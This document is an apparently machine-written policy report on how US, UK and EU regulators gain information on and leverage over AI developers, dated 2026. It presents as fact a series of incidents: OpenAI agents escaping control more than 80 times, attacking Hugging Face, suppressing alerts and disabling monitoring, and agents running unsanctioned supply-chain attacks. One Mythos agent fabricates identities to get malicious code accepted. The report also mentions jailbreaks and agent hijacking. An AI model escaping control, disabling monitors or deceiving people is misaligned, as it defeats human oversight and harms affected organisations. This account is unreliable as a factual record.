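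Since the ruling, a president can lawfully dismiss a commissioner for refusing to open, expand or drop an investigation. The ruling did not change the law on who may read a company's documents, and that law has no special exception for the White House. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and the FTC's files could influence his advice there even if he passed on no documents. No evidence has emerged that he has misused the files, but outsiders would find misuse very hard to detect.

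Trump's dismissal of the FTC's Democratic commissioners also removed people who could have read the files and publicly dissented if the investigation looked political. Congress probably cannot restore their job protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a supermajority vote before an agency like the FTC acts, so that at least one commissioner from the minority party would have to agree. This would slow the FTC down, and a president could veto the law. It would also do little good unless the agency had commissioners from the minority party.

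In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". The Federal Reserve, which holds confidential files on banks, therefore kept a protection that the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates AI developers, lost.

### California's case against OpenAI

Californians elect their attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately from the governor, so he does not depend on the governor or the president for his job. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

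Bonta does not claim that OpenAI ordered the attack, in which hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that it was foreseeable. OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it trains and tests them, and he says it ran dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He cites several kinds of evidence:

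- **Missed warnings:** In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. By its own account, it realised that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.
- **Other incidents:** OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases of sensitive health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
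- **The number of escapes:** OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).
- **Weak monitoring:** OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

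Much of this comes from OpenAI itself, so the company will find it hard to dispute the basic facts, though it has more room to dispute what they mean. A loss of control could be anything from a brief, harmless escape to the attack on Hugging Face, so the gap between 80 and 27 does not by itself show that OpenAI hid 53 serious incidents. Bonta also has to show that OpenAI's conduct broke the law, and the failure of its safeguards alone does not prove that.

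He brings the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. He does not sue directly under the state's newer reporting law for AI developers. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the violations. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

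The size of the penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 escapes were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a hypothetical one million misled customers, it would be $5 billion. This range gives Bonta leverage in settlement talks, but a judge would choose the figure, and OpenAI could appeal.

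OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

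The public cannot yet tell who is right. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the 30 September subpoena. A large company can reasonably need longer than that to collect its records, but it should not need long to list incidents it has already counted.

### What a lawsuit makes public

Before the suit, OpenAI had reason to worry about what Bonta would do with the unpublished number of escapes. He gave up the chance to trade his silence for a concession when he put the number in a public complaint, and legislators, customers and other states can now use it too. Bonta can still offer to settle, but outsiders can compare any settlement with what he alleged. A trial would not make everything public, because a judge may seal trade secrets or security details, but OpenAI would see the state's evidence and could answer it.

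An earlier California investigation of OpenAI ended in a negotiated deal. Bonta's office spent about a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to change its corporate structure. Because the office oversees charities, it could have challenged the plans in court. In October 2025 it announced that "extensive negotiations" had produced concessions on the use of charitable assets and the priority of safety, as well as a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

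The first two concessions fit the purpose of the investigation. The promise to stay is more questionable because it keeps jobs and tax revenue in California as well as keeping OpenAI within reach of the state's regulators. Nothing suggests that Bonta used secret safety information to get this promise, but it shows that an elected official with discretion over a company's future can ask for more than the legal problem requires. The promise on safety may have achieved little, since 13 months later Bonta's office accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting growth first.

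An FTC investigation can go on for years without a lawsuit or a settlement. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information on whether ChatGPT had harmed consumers, and two years later it had announced no finding. During such an investigation, a company must preserve records, pay lawyers and guess at what officials have learned. It cannot ask a judge to rule on its conduct, because the FTC has not formally accused it of anything.

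Some investigators are more open about what they ask. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) published its subpoena to OpenAI over the July incident, which defines the events under investigation. The FTC could publish most of its questions without revealing the companies' answers.

### Law enforcement or punishment?

There is a good case that the FTC and California are doing ordinary law enforcement. AI agents did break into another company, and OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of other possible incidents by late September, according to Walker. Investigators who ignored this would be neglecting their job. The FTC also pursued OpenAI and Anthropic together, although the administration's relations with Anthropic were far worse.

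The concern also crosses party lines. The attorneys general of Alabama and Pennsylvania are both Republicans. Pennsylvania's joined a coalition of states demanding answers about the breach, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's Republican attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over its safety measures. California's suit is therefore hard to dismiss as a Democratic official's attack on an unpopular company.

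However, even a justified investigation can impose large costs before anyone proves a violation. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to tell investors about a major investigation, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* pointed out about a separate inquiry into OpenAI's chatbot. eWeek put the value of Anthropic's planned offering at roughly $965 billion. If news of an investigation reduced a valuation of that size by 1%, the owners would lose $9.65 billion. In the p × L model, officials would have imposed that loss without winning in court, and a company might concede a great deal to end the investigation.

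The FTC's demand for testimony came on the day Anthropic pitched its offering to investors. Anthropic had warned in its filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the demand appeared to confirm this. The timing is weak evidence of hostility, because the plan to question AI executives had been in the news since 30 September. A better reason for suspicion is that the spokesperson named only Anthropic, although people at other companies had also received demands. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and naming one company that day could hurt it without helping investigators.

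Ferguson had also accused AI firms of frightening Americans to get a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. This is a legitimate worry for an agency that enforces competition law. But lobbying for regulation is protected speech, and the FTC would break the law if it investigated companies to punish them for it.

Courts can sometimes stop a retaliatory investigation. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked a demand for documents that the FTC, already chaired by Ferguson, had sent to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. The judge found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's social network X. The ruling was preliminary and the FTC appealed, but the case makes it harder to assume that every FTC demand is routine.

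The public evidence so far suggests that the AI investigation is ordinary enforcement. Its subject falls within the FTC's powers, and nobody has reported that officials offered to drop it in return for a political favour. A developer that received such an offer could sue, as Media Matters did, but it would have to fight the administration in public.

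## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The FTC and California's attorney general can demand a developer's secrets and seek penalties for what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) learn about dangerous models earlier, because developers let them run tests before release, but neither can fine a company or stop a launch. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

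### What the British institute sees

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak created AISI in 2023 because he thought companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI has roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Its testers attack models to see what information they can extract. In one session they sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax.

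Developers cooperate under voluntary agreements. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access to systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies do not publish. Google DeepMind and Microsoft also have agreements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August 2026 that the institute received almost every Western frontier model before deployment. But developers do not tell the institute how they train their models.

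AISI publishes many of its results and names the models it tests. Its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out six days after the company announced the model. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack hides malicious code in software that other people rely on.

The institute also shares a good deal of research only with certain agencies and companies. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each let the institute test their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government gave no "running commentary" on such tests. Naming the companies that cooperate would not help an attacker, though methods for defeating a safeguard clearly have to stay secret.

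The House of Commons committee on business and trade has had trouble arranging to question AISI in person. It asked for a meeting in July. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), committee member Charlie Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not stop a model's release. Narayan agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models", and added that Britain could not stop powerful Chinese models either.

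### The American centre

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the older agreements changed to reflect Lutnick's directives.

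The centre's more than 40 evaluations include some of advanced models that remain unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, so a company that gives the centre access to a model may also be giving access to much of the government.

The US centre is small for this work. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, put it at about 30 staff in July, with roughly $30 million in total funding since 2024. Congress gives it $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year government loan, for a total of about $15 million in 2026, and calculates that AISI, the British institute, has almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the centre's budget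 at about an eighth of AISI's. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on AISI.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

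In June officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST has still released draft guidance and assessments of Chinese models since then, including one of Kimi K3 that the centre carried out with AISI. Americans can therefore read their government's findings on some Chinese models but not on the American models that far more of them use. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

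### Flaws that developers fixed

Neither body can order a repair, but developers have made several after hearing from them:

- **GPT-5:** Before OpenAI released this model in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to the think tank CEPA.
- **ChatGPT Agent:** The American centre combined ordinary software flaws with a trick for hijacking this OpenAI product, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the problem within one business day.
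- **Claude:** British and American testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard system instead of patching it, CyberScoop reported.

These cases show that an institute can make a model safer without threatening anyone. They are less useful for judging whether an institute can restrain a company, because fixing a flaw in a safeguard protects the developer's reputation as well as the public, and much of the evidence comes from companies that chose what to disclose. None of these accounts describes a company postponing or abandoning a profitable release because an institute objected.

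Testers also can't always check whether a fix works. Maynard pointed out at the July hearing that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and that it had only interim results for Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the tests were inadequate and offered to send the committee more detail.

### Why a developer might prefer a powerless tester

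A developer has less to fear from a tester if a bad result cannot lead to a sanction. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections stood to lose $950 million from a delay, and put the chance of one at 5%, or 40% once officials knew of an unfixed jailbreak. Suppose that government testing would help it fix flaws, a benefit worth $20 million to it, but that there is a 10% chance the testers will find such a jailbreak. If they pass it to officials who can delay the release, testing has an expected cost of

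0.10 × (0.40 − 0.05) × $950 million = $33.25 million.

A developer would accept the test if it trusted the testers to keep the result from certain officials, and the public would get a safer model. Without that trust, it would refuse, and the government would learn nothing.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, defended the American centre on similar grounds a month before the executive order. He warned that if developers needed approval before release, an administration could extract concessions, perhaps starting with protection against cyber weapons and later extending to a model's answers about federal policy. He argued that voluntary testing at the centre would let the government prepare for a threat without giving it that power.

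A developer's reasons for accepting a test change if refusing one is itself risky. After the export controls on Anthropic, a developer might let the centre test its models mainly to avoid looking uncooperative. It would then have a reason to help the testers as little as possible, for example by not telling them about weaknesses its own staff already knew about.

Separation is also looser in practice than in this example. AISI passes what it learns to Britain's national security agencies and to the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps to protect critical infrastructure. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. British officials can use the findings to prepare defences, but by Narayan's account they cannot block the model. In the United States, Lutnick both oversaw the testers and signed the June letter that took Anthropic's models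 offline.

### Findings that carried little weight

Lutnick does not seem to have turned a test result into a sanction, though his two roles would have made that easy. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model just days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and nobody in the government had a legal duty to listen to the centre.

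The officials with the power to act therefore relied on a tip from Amazon, while experts in their own department had little say. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, concludes that Congress has to solve two separate problems, building a credible evaluator and giving somebody the authority to act on its findings. He would have one agency do both, with fixed terms for its leaders and court review of its orders. Developers would then have reason to fear the tester, which would lose an advantage of the current arrangement, but sanctions would depend on evidence.

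The centre may have had more influence over the release of GPT-5.6 a few weeks later. It ran further tests before the White House stopped asking OpenAI to limit access, and these may have helped to end the restrictions. The government published no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests reassured officials or simply took place while they negotiated.

In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, but the bill would leave its work much as it is.

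### The White House moves closer

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were to report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

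A White House official explained the move by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This argument is reasonable, given that the administration largely bypassed the testers when making those decisions in June. The move might also bring the centre more money and attention.

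Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. If the testers answer to them, the officials who ask a company to hold back a model will also supervise the people who judge how dangerous it is. Those officials could learn of a weakness before the developer could fix it, or press the testers to soften a finding about a company they favoured. Nobody has reported either, but the centre's reviews are unpublished, so a changed finding would be hard to notice.

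### Who depends on whom?

Some worry that governments will use what testers know against companies, while critics of voluntary testing worry that companies have too much influence over the testers. A developer can withdraw access whenever it likes, so an institute has a reason to keep it happy, perhaps by softening a report or accepting too little time for its tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found AISI technically excellent but dependent on companies' goodwill and disconnected from regulatory action. It called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

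Personal ties could add to the pressure. AISI hires from the companies it tests, and some employees have described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Someone who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to embarrass it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Other public bodies have been less strict. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research funder while working for Anthropic as a lobbyist. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

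The American centre's duties conflict. Besides testing models, it is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A serious finding about an American model could give those governments a reason to regulate it. Even so, it was the administration that stopped the centre's reports, while OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

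Narayan replied to the critics that Britain had kept its access through "capability, not statute". As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained models before deployment by passing a law, and Britain was the only one to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all given them voluntarily. On this view, developers come back because the testers are good. Governments also know things about weapons and foreign intelligence that a company cannot easily learn elsewhere. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives such expertise as a reason for the partnership.

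AISI's record gives this reply some support. In late July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during 122 of the institute's own test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One Mythos agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. AISI disclosed this although it embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. OpenAI also did not cut off access after the critical report on GPT-6 Astra in September. By December, AISI had tested the company's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off.

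Developers have thus tolerated bad publicity, but it is not yet known whether they would tolerate a finding by the institute that stopped a launch. Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". It depends on the US government as well as the companies, and Byrne noted in July that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models.

Britain's one threat in reserve is regulation. Narayan told Sandle that the government would consider it if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, so a developer that denied AISI access would strengthen the case for a law. It is uncertain how much this worries American companies, because Narayan also conceded that Britain has less room to act when none of these developers is based there.

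## Reporting laws in the United States and the European Union

The British government gets early access to new AI models without having passed a law to require it. California and the European Union now require developers to report to them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government also required developers to report to it until January 2025, when a new president abolished the requirement.

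### A federal duty that lasted 15 months

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful models to notify the federal government when they trained one that could seriously threaten national security or public health. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that day.

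Few companies had much to report at first. The reporting duty began at 10^26 computing operations in training, probably more than any model then on the market had needed. The law firm Covington told clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems.

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described it as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Hegseth later threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

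In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, and the Congressional Research Service noted that some of the tasks in it resembled those in the order he had revoked.

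Neither president needed a vote in Congress to start or stop the reporting. Officials who want to know about dangerous models therefore cannot count on an executive order to outlast the president who signed it. Developers cannot count on an order to protect them either, because a president can remove its limits on the government as easily as its reporting duties.

### What California requires

California put its duty in a statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, keeps Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. It calls any company above the threshold a frontier developer and gives extra duties to "large" ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The main duties are:

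- **Published safety plans:** A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it.
- **Published reports on new models:** A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report has to summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.
- **Confidential summaries:** A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses itself.
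- **Incident reports:** Any frontier developer must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single event will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Only one category of incident requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

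Nobody is known to have been hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if the agents' conduct fell under the deception category, which lawyers could argue either way. This may partly explain why California's attorney general based his suit against OpenAI on older laws.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed the bill through amendments. They limited several kinds of incident to those that result in harm, made the assessments of internal models confidential instead of public, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

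The public cannot obtain the incident reports or internal assessments through California's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of incidents, without the developers' names. It is also allowed, but not required, to pass individual incident reports to the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.

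Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can also sue if their company punishes them for warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These employees matter for informational leverage because they can tell officials things that the company's own summaries leave out.

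### New York's stricter version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after getting the legislature to agree to changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she considered the original text too broad and vague, and the amendments she signed on 27 March brought it close to California's law.

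The final text of New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word, so it will leave out many of the same incidents. It requires faster reports, though, giving a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer must also send its summaries of internal risks every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule.

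The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the agency Maria Vullo ran when the alleged deal with Lloyd's was made. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ten violations could cost a large developer up to $28 million in New York and $10 million in California. The New York law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, and the reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

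One of the law's requirements is a little like a licence. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. The statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer. But the section does not let the office refuse a filing because it considers a model dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a large developer.

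The office has more power over information. It can write rules that require further reports or publications, for example about what happened after an incident. It can also send reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they pass a report on, whereas New York officials may choose whether to take such risks into account.

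New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the law. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September. She said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would go far beyond reporting. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit a week later. A third state law, in Illinois, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

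### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not passed a law to stop them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

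Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power. His claim about the president is well supported, since an executive order binds federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. The courts decide whether an existing federal law overrides a state's, and by late November they had not ruled on the administration's theories.

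The administration may still get some of what it wants without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had its own reasons to rewrite the law, but a state that has to defend a lawsuit and could lose federal grants is under much the same pressure as a company that faces a sanction.

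In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting.

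After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule that protects people more than the federal one. That would preserve New York's 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective when the two are worded differently.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so federal officials could in principle write contract terms that displace part of it. California can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, even if that standard does not require reports to the state. New York allows the same substitution but requires that the state receive a copy of each report.

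### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, secure it against theft, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the Commission.

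A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. A company that signs it promises to give the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time it releases a model, with limited exceptions. It also promises to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harms within 15. Unlike the two state laws, the Code covers a serious break-in by an AI agent even if nobody is hurt. A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

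The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, the Commission can now demand documents, examine a model directly, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the highest fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the Act, the greater amount applies, so a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

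The European Commission's most severe power is to take a model off the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No American reporting law gives officials a similar power.

The Act limits how the Commission can use these powers. When the Commission requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose. It must consult a board of national representatives before it examines a model. Before it fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A lawsuit doesn't suspend a measure unless a judge orders it.

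Officials must also protect trade secrets and source code. The public can request the Commission's documents under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can usually refuse requests in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation. An overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh those reasons, whereas the two state laws exempt the reports from public access outright.

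### The first four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the riskiest models got extra questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received a request. If so, the requests were more a general check than a campaign against one or two developers.

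OpenAI and Anthropic then had to explain their summer incidents. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were not enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, partly because its duties concern models placed on the EU market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

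*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more details in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

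Critics in Europe mostly worry that the Commission knows too little. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, 高 reported. LawAI states that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI gave notice after the post or Benifei had not heard about it. Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

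The EU has also amended the Act, mainly to give companies more time in other areas. Rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, now start in December 2027 or August 2028 instead of 2026 or 2027. The amendments left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place.

### How much is left to officials

| Decision | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
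| Requiring more information | Needs a new statute or a lawsuit | The state office can write new rules | The Commission can request whatever it needs to assess compliance |
| Seeking a penalty | The attorney general decides, and a court sets the amount | The attorney general decides, and a court sets the amount | The Commission decides and sets the amount, subject to court review |
| Stopping a model | No power under SB 53 | Only a bar on operating without registration | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

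California's SB 53 gives officials the least to bargain with, because it specifies most of what a company must report and the penalty is small. In the p × L model, a developer certain to be fined $1 million would make concessions costing at most $1 million to avoid the fine. It would accept up to $380 million in costs to avoid a 40% chance of the hypothetical $950 million delay.

An incident report may be more useful to an official than the fine. California's emergency office can pass a report to the attorney general, who could use it in a larger case under the state's consumer-protection law. In both states, however, the governor controls the office that receives the reports, while voters separately elect the attorney general, who can sue. A bargain like the one Vullo allegedly offered would be harder to keep if the attorney general had the same report, but neither law guarantees that the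 attorney general gets it.

The European Commission receives the reports, judges them, sets the fine and can remove the model, so it has far more leverage than either state. It also negotiates with Washington over trade and AI, which could tempt it to soften or toughen enforcement for diplomatic reasons. But the Act limits the Commission's demands to matters of compliance and systemic risk, and a company can contest them in court. A demand to drop a lawsuit or silence a critic would plainly fall outside those limits, although an official could still make one in private.

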